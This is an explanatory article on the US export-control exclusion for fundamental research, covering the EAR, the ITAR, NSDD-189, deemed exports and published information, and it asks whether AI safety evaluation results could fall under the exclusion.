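# The fundamental research exclusion: when research results stay outside export control, and whether AI safety evaluations can

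## How information comes under export control

The fundamental research exclusion is a rule in United States export law that keeps the results of open research outside export control. It covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The policy dates from NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive that made classification (formal government secrecy) the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. The exclusion usually lets a university laboratory with students from many countries discuss its findings without export licences.

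AI safety evaluations test an AI model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour, for example whether it can help a novice grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. Their results range from raw transcripts to a single summary score. Testers write some results for publication and others for one company or government office, and a few may contain the kind of knowledge that export law is meant to keep from certain countries. Which research results stay outside export control, and whether evaluation results are among them, depends first on how information comes under control.

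### Two departments and two lists

Export law covers information as well as goods. Emailing a drawing, taking a laptop with a file on it abroad, or giving a foreign visitor a technical briefing can each be an export.

Most US export controls fall under two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the US Munitions List. Items on that list are specially designed for military use, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory. The Treasury Department administers economic sanctions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their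 own rules for nuclear exports.

The EAR use the term "technology" for controlled information, and the ITAR use "technical data" for roughly the same sort of information about military items. The ITAR also cover "defense services", so teaching a foreign national how to design a weapon can be an export even if the teacher hands over no document.

With very few exceptions, anyone who exports an item on the Munitions List needs a licence from the State Department, wherever the item is going. Under the EAR, the same technology may need a licence for one country but not for another. A general-purpose AI model has civilian uses, so the model and what people learn by testing it are more likely to fall under the EAR than the Munitions List. The results of testing how well a model designs missile guidance could still fall under the Munitions List.

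### The order of questions under the EAR

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, part of the regulations, takes exporters through steps numbered up to 29. Many concern foreign factories, ships and customs forms. For information leaving the United States, four questions matter: whether it is technology or software, whether it is subject to the EAR, whether it is on the control list, and whether the country, recipient or use makes a licence necessary.

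In export control, "technology" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, defines it as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including speech, a blueprint, a formula, a table or what a visitor sees on a tour. But it must be necessary for one of those activities, so a protocol for growing a listed bacterium in quantity is technology, while the number of people the bacterium kills each year is not.

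According to a note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not fit the definition is outside the EAR, apart from some separate rules on foreign boycotts. Whether research is open enough to qualify for the exclusion therefore matters only if the results contain technology or software.

Technology and software are "subject to the EAR" if they are in the United States or are of US origin, wherever they are. Foreign technology that draws on controlled US technology is also subject to the EAR, usually when the US share exceeds 25 per cent of its value. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations, and for certain items any amount is enough.

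Information is outside the EAR if another department has exclusive charge of it, as the State Department does for munitions, and the exporter then follows that department's rules. The EAR also do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, the content of university catalogue courses, or published patents. Americans still may not support the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or of missiles, even if the information they supply is public.

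The exclusion also applies only to information and software. A biologist may be free to publish a paper on a microbe but still need a licence to ship a vial of it.

Information can be subject to the EAR without requiring an export licence. BIS warns readers not to confuse the two, since "subject to the EAR" means only that the information falls within the bureau's authority. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the remaining questions, the first of which is how the information is classified under the Commerce Control List.

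Each entry on that list has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Exporters look up the entry themselves and are liable for mistakes, although BIS must tell anyone who asks which entry applies. Exporters then check the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control. An X where the destination country and the reason meet means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a standing licence exception applies.

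Anything subject to the EAR but absent from the list falls into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters of EAR99 information skip the Country Chart, and they can usually send it where they like. Three sorts of limit remain:

- embargoed places, which in the text of May 2026 meant Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, with further restrictions for Russia, Belarus and parts of Ukraine;
- listed parties, including people and firms under a denial order, with whom BIS rarely authorises any dealings;
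- prohibited uses, among them work on weapons of mass destruction.

A chemist who keeps an unlisted (EAR99) laboratory method as a trade secret can ordinarily email it to a firm in Oslo without a licence, but she needs one to email it to a firm in Havana. Once she has published the method in a journal, the EAR's embargo provisions no longer prevent her from sending it to Havana. An EAR99 item can lose that status, because BIS can move it to a temporary entry on the control list while deciding how to treat it.

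The limits on recipients and uses also apply to listed information, in addition to any Country Chart requirements. BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer lets exporters rely on what the recipient tells them unless there are "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, so they do not have to investigate every correspondent. BIS also tells exporters not to discourage customers from saying what they want the item for.

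An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling one company or university that it now needs a licence for specified items going to specified recipients or places, or for specified activities (BIS, 2024). BIS's rules on end uses require the letter's recipient to stop even a shipment already in transit until it has the licence. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaching any other licence requirement. Commerce sent such a letter to the AI developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

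### Deemed exports

Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Release can happen in conversation, in writing, or by letting someone inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology from it. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, or releases to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

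If a laboratory in California intends to keep its method for producing a controlled pathogen unpublished, a researcher who shows that method to a British colleague in the same office has exported technology to the United Kingdom, even though nothing has crossed a border. She usually needs no licence, because BIS's *Control Policy* requires one for technology for producing listed pathogens for every destination except members of the Australia Group, which include Britain. The group is an association of states that agree on common control lists for chemical and biological items.

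Until December 2023, the researcher would have needed a licence for a colleague from any foreign country. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) then dropped most of that requirement for members of the Australia Group. In the rule, BIS pointed out that in 2021 it had approved about 1,000 applications to send listed pathogens, toxins and the related technology to those countries, and had refused none.

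Two toxins kept the stricter treatment, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows that one is ricin. If the demonstration in California were about making ricin, the researcher would need a licence before her British colleague could watch. If the colleague were a Chinese citizen without permanent residency elsewhere, the researcher would need a licence for the other listed pathogens too, because China is outside the Australia Group. BIS would then consider, among other things, whether the release would make a material contribution to a biological weapon.

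The EAR and the ITAR also count nationality differently. For a deemed export under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person has ever held counts, along with any current permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. A scientist who was born a Chinese citizen and later became a British citizen is therefore British under the EAR but both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

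Storing unclassified technology on a foreign server does not count as an export if the owner protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in one of a group of restricted countries. However, someone who gives a foreign colleague a password, knowing that it will open a controlled file, needs the same authorisation as they would to share the file itself.

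### Export control, classification and confidentiality

Different parties impose export control, classification and contractual confidentiality, and each bars different people from the information. People who handle sensitive results often confuse the three.

Export control keeps information from particular foreign countries, people and uses. The EAR do not require an American to get permission before showing unclassified controlled technology to another American in the United States. Information is controlled because of what it contains, even if no official has read or stamped it, and the person holding it has to work out whether it is controlled. People can easily breach export controls by accident, especially in a laboratory where nobody thinks of a conversation across a desk as an export.

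Information becomes classified when a government official determines that it must stay secret for national security. After that, even Americans may not see it unless they have a clearance and need it for their work. Classification and export control overlap in a few places. Under the EAR, for instance, only unclassified technology can count as published. But the possibility of classification alone does not restrict a research project. BIS states that a general reminder of the government's right to classify is not a specific national security control. Export officials also use "classify" to mean finding an item's place on the control list, which has nothing to do with secrecy. Other rules cover controlled unclassified information, which agencies must safeguard although it is not secret, and Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons information.

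Contractual confidentiality is a promise, such as the non-disclosure agreement an AI company may ask outside testers to sign before they see an unreleased model. It binds the people who made it, and the usual remedy for a breach is a lawsuit. Export officials are not involved, and the promise may cover information with no security interest, such as a launch date.

A private agreement can still change how export law treats research. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a confidentiality agreement related to research, or letting a sponsor dictate which results they may publish, would bring the research under export control. This is a sound caution for scientists, but research under export control does not always need a license to be shared. Losing the exclusion makes the technology in the results subject to the EAR, and whether a license is required then depends on how the technology is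 classified on the control list, the destination country, the recipient and the use. A tester who has signed such an agreement may find that her unpublished results are now subject to the EAR but classified as EAR99, and that export law still lets her email them to a colleague in London. The company that required the agreement may still object under the contract.

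## NSDD-189 and the policy of keeping basic research open

President Ronald Reagan issued NSDD-189 after nearly ten years of argument in Washington over whether American scientists were helping the Soviet Union arm itself.

### From the Bucy report to the directive

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on how the United States should control technology exports. The group, led by Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy, concluded that officials should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how for designing and manufacturing them. Because people carry know-how with them, controlling it meant taking an interest in what scientists and engineers told foreign colleagues. In a 1985 *Physics Today* essay, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, IBM's chief scientist, Lewis Branscomb, dated the quarrel over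 scientific communication to the Bucy report.

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study of the question by the National Academy of Sciences. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and the open exchange of fundamental research had contributed little.

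President Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), summarises the Corson report and adds two concerns. Intelligence studies had found that research at universities and federal laboratories was a small but significant target for Eastern Bloc spies, and a bigger problem might develop as government, universities and industry did more research together. The White House chose openness knowing that foreign intelligence services were interested in American campuses.

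According to Branscomb, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) spent two years getting the issue settled. He also credited Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, with understanding the scientists' difficulties. The directive is dated 21 September 1985. The White House (1985) announced it six days later and described free exchange of unclassified research as necessary to "a free society and an expanding economy".

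### The text of the directive

The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Practical research can therefore count as fundamental. For example, an engineer who studies how a class of alloys cracks under heat, and publishes as others in her field do, is doing fundamental research, while a manufacturer perfecting its own turbine blade is not. The export regulations have their own definition, which adds conditions.

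Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The policy allows exceptions, but where national security requires control, the means is classification. An official at a funding agency who thinks an unclassified result is too dangerous to release cannot simply ask the professor to keep it quiet. The professor may publish unless someone with the authority to classify the result does so. Branscomb thought this was a real constraint on agencies, because everyone understood how classification worked and many campuses would refuse a classified project altogether.

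Agencies must also decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant or contract, so a university knows the terms before it hires anyone. The protection is incomplete because agencies must periodically review their grants for potential classification, and they may classify a project that began as open research.

The directive's last sentence forbids any restriction on conducting or reporting unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Critics objected to this exception within months. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it a loophole. The article pointed to the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies kept whatever power Congress had given them to control unclassified information, but did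 not mention any need for openness or caution in using it.

Branscomb, who welcomed the directive, had noticed the same gap. He named two laws that might fill it, the statute behind the ITAR and the Export Administration Act, which then authorised the Commerce Department's controls. Through its rule on deemed exports, the Commerce Department could in principle have restricted what the directive required funding agencies to leave unrestricted.

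The objection was correct about the wording, but in practice the export regulations have mostly followed the directive. When Branscomb wrote, the Commerce Department was redrafting its rules on research, largely with language from a task force that OSTP had convened. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes today's exclusion in the EAR as consistent with the directive. Cole Donovan, a former OSTP assistant director for research security, likewise finds in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that export control regimes have generally stayed in line with it. This consistency still depends on regulations that the Commerce Department can amend under its statutory powers.

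A presidential directive is an order to the executive branch, so it binds agencies such as the NSF and the Pentagon when they fund research. Congress can still restrict research by passing a law, and a private sponsor can still demand secrecy in a contract. A later president can also withdraw the directive without a vote.

The directive covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Branscomb pointed out that, in principle, the policy also covered open, nonproprietary research in company laboratories. But the clauses on classification and reporting apply only to federally funded work. They leave out most American research, which Donovan notes is done by industry and the defence sector. A company that tests its own AI model at its own expense gets no protection from NSDD-189. It has to rely on the exclusion in the export regulations, which does not depend on who pays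 for the research.

### The argument for openness and the case against it

The White House reasoned that free exchange made American science strong, and that the country's security depended on that strength. The Corson panel's finding that little leaked from campuses suggested that openness did little harm, so on this view its benefits outweighed the losses.

Critics in Congress think keeping research open is riskier now than it was during the Cold War. Their concern is China, which has far more extensive research ties with the United States than the Soviet Union had. According to Mayer Brown, House reports since 2024 have described joint institutes, talent recruitment programmes and university partnerships as routes by which American-funded research reaches the Chinese military. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, similarly says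 that some foreign governments exploit open research environments to avoid the cost of doing the research themselves.

One of the critics' cases concerns a professor at Stanford. In February 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about the professor's Chinese collaborations. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were with a Beijing research centre on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign parties. The number of joint papers shows a close and lasting relationship with an institution linked to China's nuclear weapons programme. To establish that the centre learned anything it could not have read in the published papers, investigators would need evidence of what the laboratories exchanged outside them.

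Universities accept part of the criticism. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, quoted a letter in which the Association of American Universities (AAU) and its counterpart for public and land-grant universities agreed that the government must prohibit some collaborations. They argued that Americans gain more from joint work in areas such as global health and basic science, including work with China, than they would from cutting ties completely. In a separate letter, the AAU said that collaborations in Pentagon-funded fundamental research add to the country's competitive advantage. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, also warned that a broad ban on collaboration would damage the exchange of knowledge on which scientific and economic progress depends.

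The Corson report cannot settle this dispute, because it examined a different rival more than forty years ago. The benefits and harms of open research are still hard to weigh, because the benefits are spread over decades and many countries, and officials are least likely to discuss the worst leaks in public.

Donovan adds that exclusion also does harm, and gives two examples. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of Communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile programme. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish mathematician, returned home from the United States because he lacked long-term research funding. The Chinese company Huawei later built on his work on the error-correcting codes used in 5G networks. Qian's case is good evidence that driving a scientist out can backfire. Arıkan's case is harder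 for supporters of openness to use, because it also shows a foreign company turning theoretical research into a commercial lead.

The policy also assumes that rivals gain less from papers than from know-how. A foreign laboratory may learn from a published article that a new ceramic exists and how strong it is. It is much less likely to get from it the furnace settings, the record of failed batches or the technicians who can tell when something has gone wrong. Donovan argues that individual discoveries are not necessarily enough to derive a whole military technology. Donovan also cites a 2019 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which based the exemption for fundamental research on the idea that knowledge so general cannot be controlled.

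This reasoning is weakest for applied research, where a paper can quickly lead to a product. As an OSTP official, Donovan heard security agencies complain that many "basic" projects had obvious security uses, and agreed with them. Some defence work on computing and hypersonic flight, for instance, is labelled basic even though the field is named for an application. Donovan also grants that AI can now combine scattered findings faster than a team of graduate students, which makes a large body of harmless papers more useful to a rival than it was in 1985. Donovan would respond by governing how people use AI and leaving the rules for scientific publishing unchanged.

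The emphasis on know-how can even support the critics' case. People pass on practical skill by working side by side, and joint institutes and recruitment programmes bring them together. Someone who believes that papers give away little can therefore consistently want limits on shared laboratories. The importance of know-how is a strong argument for open publication but a much weaker one for unrestricted collaboration.

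Finally, the rules are clear when research is either classified or open, but if officials can also call it "sensitive", scientists have to guess what those officials will object to later. Donovan reports that university administrators facing this ambiguity tend to take the most cautious course available, while researchers who find a place too restrictive can leave for another. Restricted results are also harder to pass to American companies, particularly start-ups that cannot afford to have all their employees vetted.

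The objection to a two-way choice is that it works only if somebody is able to classify. Donovan supports the choice but points out that neither the NSF nor the National Institutes of Health has an official authorised to make original decisions to classify information as secret or top secret. A programme officer who is worried about a result has to refer it to another agency, and Donovan has been told that such reviews almost never happen. Some results may therefore be open only because nobody was in a position to consider classifying them.

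It is unclear how much harm this has done. Donovan concedes that there are few examples of damage from disclosing early-stage research, but expects the risk to grow as the science agencies fund work closer to application. If that is right, the agencies need people who can make classification decisions. A new category between open and secret would bring back the uncertainty that the directive was written to remove.

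### Where the directive stands in late 2026

Later administrations have kept the policy. In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, wrote to the former defence secretary Harold Brown that NSDD-189 would remain in effect while the government reviewed its export controls on basic research. In May 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the military departments not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless the work was classified or the law required it. Another Pentagon memorandum, which the AAU has posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, deals with research under contract and has a copy of the directive attached.

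NSDD-189 is still in force. The pressure on it comes from what officials call research security, a separate body of policy that mostly concerns the people and institutions a researcher works with.

That policy is based on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021. It requires people with significant influence over federally funded research to disclose foreign ties that could create a conflict of interest or commitment. Guidance from the Biden administration added that institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research funds must run security programmes that include training in cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. According to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), universities were still waiting in February for agencies to put the certification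 requirement into effect.

NSPM-33 does not regulate what researchers may publish. Donovan complains that it protects the government's money but not ideas, because an applicant whom an agency rejects over foreign ties can still offer the idea to another government.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone further by publishing a list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The list stems from section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. In August 2026 it had 130 entries, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*. The list includes major universities such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Moscow State.

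Congress attached a funding ban to the list in the 2025 act and extended it in section 215 of the 2026 act. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, from fiscal year 2026 the department may not fund fundamental research at a university if the work involves collaboration with a listed institution or uses its equipment. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 applied a similar ban to companies on the section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. It also ordered more spot checks and the development of automated vetting of research projects.

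These rules restrict whom a researcher may work with, while NSDD-189 covers whether an agency may stop her from publishing. A professor with a Pentagon grant can post her unclassified results online, where engineers at Shanghai Jiao Tong can read them. If she ran the experiments jointly with those engineers, the Pentagon could no longer fund the project, but the collaboration alone would not bring her results under export control. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR generally permit work even with nationals of countries of concern if the research meets the exclusion's conditions.

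Both kinds of rule affect co-authored papers. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* lists the four main risk factors that the department's 2026 guide for reviewing grant proposals keeps: foreign talent programmes, funding from countries or entities of concern, foreign patent applications, and affiliations with certain foreign entities. In the guide, the department tells reviewers that co-authorship and joint patents are useful evidence of risk but are not enough on their own to deny funding. Yet in its introduction to the section 1286 list, it warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal money. A cautious scientist could easily read that warning as a reason not to write the paper, although no rule forbids her to publish it.

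Enforcement became much more visible in the second half of 2026. In August the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American institutions to review their ties with entities on the section 1286 list and with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-sponsored language and culture centres. They had to assess whether the ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the institutions had two weeks to comply and could lose funding if they did not.

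In a press statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP supported the order and called for "real consequences" for universities that repeatedly ignored security guidelines. According to the committee, the audits had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations by 19 October. This shows that the threat to funding worked, but the number doesn't measure how many of the collaborations had put anything sensitive at risk.

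Congress has so far rejected the broadest proposals. The House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the 2026 defence bill. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) says the measure would have barred every federal research agency from supporting researchers who collaborated with "foreign adversaries". It would have looked back over five years of their work and counted taking part in conferences as collaboration. A funding rule that broad comes close to restricting communication, because conferences are one of the main places where scientists report results. AIP reported that the final bill left the measure out after opposition from university groups and the American Physical Society.

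The final act also omitted a proposal to make universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. The AAU had objected to a related House provision, a three-year ban on some researchers taking jobs with foreign entities of concern, arguing that universities have no means of enforcing it. The AAU says it has supported the narrower ban based on the section 1286 list.

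Other bills would extend the Pentagon's approach to the rest of the government. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with a wide range of Chinese institutions. Moolenaar's Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would bar federal research funding for collaboration with entities the government has identified as security risks. He was still urging Congress to pass it in October 2026. By then, the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Bills that the present Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

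## What counts as fundamental research and as published information

NSDD-189 limits what funding agencies may restrict, but the export regulations determine whether a scientist can email her data to a colleague abroad. In the EAR, section 734.8 covers the results of fundamental research and section 734.7 covers published information. The ITAR have narrower versions of both rules.

### The test in the EAR

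Technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it "arises during, or results from" fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Section 734.8, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly in their community. The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule that took effect that September.

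The definition covers a wide range of subjects. BIS left out NSDD-189's words "basic and applied" because other regulations define them in many different ways and because it thought the test should be whether the research was meant for publication. It added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its advisory committees. BIS maintains that its definition has the same scope as the directive's, so a university whose compliance manual uses the directive's wording can keep that wording.

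BIS says in its FAQ on the rule that research is fundamental mainly because its results are customarily published and shared broadly. The regulation does not specify how common publication must be, or whose practices count. This rarely matters in an established field such as virology, but it leaves more room for argument in a field where some laboratories publish a kind of finding that others withhold. In such a field, a laboratory's own publication record is probably its best evidence that its research is fundamental.

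Whether research meets the condition about restrictions depends on what the researchers have accepted, such as a contract that lets a sponsor withhold findings. BIS considered requiring research to be "non-proprietary", but twenty commenters objected, most because they found the term vague. The exclusion allows some kinds of prepublication review, such as a brief check for patentable inventions.

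BIS also changed its draft to cover both technology and software. Thirty-two commenters had asked for a similar change, arguing that scientists may write their findings in computer code as well as in ordinary language. BIS rejected a request to extend the exclusion to physical goods produced by research because it thought the policy reasons for the exclusion apply only to technology and software.

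The words "arises during" extend the exclusion beyond the final paper to methods, unfinished analyses and remarks at a laboratory meeting. In an example from BIS, a British and an American university are jointly trying to identify what transmits the Marburg virus, and they are free to publish both their results and the technology they were given. The two teams can discuss their methods and findings without a licence, and foreign members of the American laboratory can take part. When BIS wrote the example, the American university would still have needed a licence to send virus samples to Britain.

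Under section 734.8, research results meet the condition that researchers intend to publish them to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it. There is also no general deadline for publication. BIS removed a reference to delay from its draft after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to how sensitive they are.

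### What the 2016 revision changed

Before the revision, the EAR had separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and companies. Researchers elsewhere, such as at an independent non-profit institute, came under the company rules. Company research could already qualify as fundamental research, but only from the time, and to the extent, that the researchers were free to release it without restriction or delay for proprietary or security reasons.

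BIS replaced these provisions with a single test. It now advises that fundamental research is identified by the type of research and the intent and freedom to publish it, so in principle it does not matter where the research is done or at what type of institution.

Two parts of the old structure remain. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can rely on their own institution's system for releasing information. Universities also keep a presumption that their research is fundamental, although BIS moved it from the regulation to its guidance after eleven commenters asked it not to. BIS argued that the presumption changes nothing, since research either meets the criteria or does not. The presumption may still help a university in a dispute, because someone would have to show that the research did not meet the criteria.

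Some universities give their staff stricter advice. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, says the exclusion does not cover research done outside the United States. This is correct for the ITAR but too cautious for the EAR, as BIS's answer about where research is done and its Marburg example show.

### Published information

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The section gives these examples:

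- subscriptions open to anyone who wants them;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- posting on a public website, or unlimited release in any other form;
- submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

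Under the last example, an American scientist can send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal without a licence, even though the editor may reject it.

BIS interprets several of these examples generously. An invitation-only conference still counts as open if the organisers choose attendees for their scientific competence and charge a fee reasonably related to the cost. They may ban recordings, but the conference is no longer open if they stop attendees from taking notes. Copyright does not count as a restriction on passing information on. A library still counts as open if it checks identity cards at the door for security.

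Section 734.7 applies regardless of where the information came from. A company can publish a manufacturing process it has kept secret for ten years, and the process is then outside the EAR. According to BIS, the EAR do not restrict anyone from publishing research results, although a researcher who breaks an agreement with a sponsor may face penalties under other laws.

Some commenters thought this made the rule too easy to exploit. One called internet posting a loophole because the website might be obscure and the regulation does not specify how long the material must stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse, but BIS kept the rule. The critics are right that publication can put sensitive technology beyond export control, but preventing this would mean requiring permission to publish, which raises constitutional problems.

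The first of two exceptions for unclassified material concerns certain encryption software, which stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets separate conditions. BIS noted in 2016 that encryption source code was outside the EAR when printed in a book but subject to it in electronic form.

The second exception, added in January 2020, covers files for making guns. The non-profit Defense Distributed had posted designs for 3D-printed guns in 2013, and the State Department promptly advised it to take them down, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Under the exception, software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in an electronic format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Both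 exceptions mainly cover files that a machine can use directly, so they don't affect most scientific writing.

### Before and after release

The two rules matter at different stages of a project. Suppose a chemist with several foreign students works for two years on a controlled class of materials. Any conversation with them about her data could be a deemed export, and the published-information rule does not yet help her because the public has no access to the data. During those two years she relies on the fundamental research exclusion.

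Once a researcher submits a paper, she can rely on section 734.7 for its contents. After publication, it no longer matters whether the research was fundamental, who paid for it or what she intended. Before publication, the fundamental research exclusion stops covering a result if she decides to keep it secret.

BIS's example of an old doctoral thesis shows how the rules work together. The author wants to send a colleague overseas a copy of a thesis on controlled technology that has never been generally distributed. If the thesis is readily available in the university library, it counts as published. Otherwise, the author can still send it without a licence if it came from fundamental research. If neither rule applies, the thesis is subject to the EAR.

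### The narrower rules in the ITAR

The ITAR treat fundamental research as one of eight forms of "public domain" information, which is not technical data. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) quotes the definition in full. The definition covers basic and applied research in science and engineering at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, where researchers ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. Research does not qualify if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if government funding comes with specific controls on access to the results. The limit to American institutions appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) and was still there in February 2026, when CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, last checked for updates.

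This arrangement leaves the status of unpublished results ambiguous, because the ITAR define the public domain as information "which is published". On a strict reading, a university laboratory's unpublished data would not qualify. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, reports that people commonly interpret the definition as putting research results outside the ITAR. This interpretation makes better sense of the text, since results already in journals and libraries would not need a separate entry for fundamental research. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed removing the ambiguity by giving the results of fundamental research their own definition, but the old wording remains.

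Other parts of the public-domain definition are also narrower than the EAR's equivalent. Distribution at a conference counts only if the conference is in the United States, and the definition does not mention websites. It includes public release in any form, but only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a person needs the government's approval to publish technical data for the first time. An earlier version of the regulations made whoever wanted to publish responsible for obtaining approval, according to the Small Arms Defense Journal's *First Amendment Rights Versus the ITAR*. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that requiring such approval for privately generated, unclassified information violated the Constitution.

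The State Department revived the argument in 2015 with a proposal that would have stated that technical data is not in the public domain if someone has made it public without authorisation from the department, the Pentagon's Office of Security Review or another official with the necessary authority. The department insisted that this requirement was not new. Export Law Blog called the result a catch-22, because even a picture of a B-52 bomber might not be in the public domain until the government had explicitly approved its release.

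Stagg, a New York law firm, sued because it wanted to use published technical data in free teaching materials. In 2019 a district judge found that the ITAR does not make public-domain status depend on prior approval, as Courthouse News reported. The Second Circuit agreed in December 2020 that the firm needed no licence to republish such material. It then vacated the lower court's judgment and dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the licensing system was constitutional. The State Department never adopted its proposed amendment.

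The court's reasoning protects people who repeat what is already public, but gives much less protection to the person who publishes first. An earlier judge in the case had refused to suspend the approval requirements, partly because the order would have covered unpublished, privately generated data, and she expected serious harm to national security. The best argument against a general approval requirement is that only one of the eight entries mentions approval. The argument for one is that without it, anyone could remove a weapon design from control by printing it in a magazine.

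Combining public sources can also raise export control problems. In a 2013 notice, which the Second Circuit quotes, the State Department confirmed that using publicly available information is not a defense service. But it added that people who combine such data for use in a weapon usually have to draw on proprietary information or create a data set that is not itself public.

### Companies and non-profit laboratories

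Under the EAR, a company or an independent non-profit laboratory faces the same test as a university, but without the presumption that favours universities. If its researchers are free to publish their results and intend to, they can discuss unpublished work with foreign colleagues. This holds even when the foreign partner is on the Entity List, since BIS advises that the list's licensing requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that remains limited to fundamental research.

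Under the ITAR, the same laboratory cannot use the entry for fundamental research. Unless another exemption applies, its unpublished technical data stays controlled until it enters the public domain by some other route, even if the laboratory firmly intends to publish. Until then, the laboratory needs a licence before a foreign employee may see the data. If it is the first to publish, it faces the unresolved dispute over whether publication needs approval. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both, which discourages laboratories from testing the rules.

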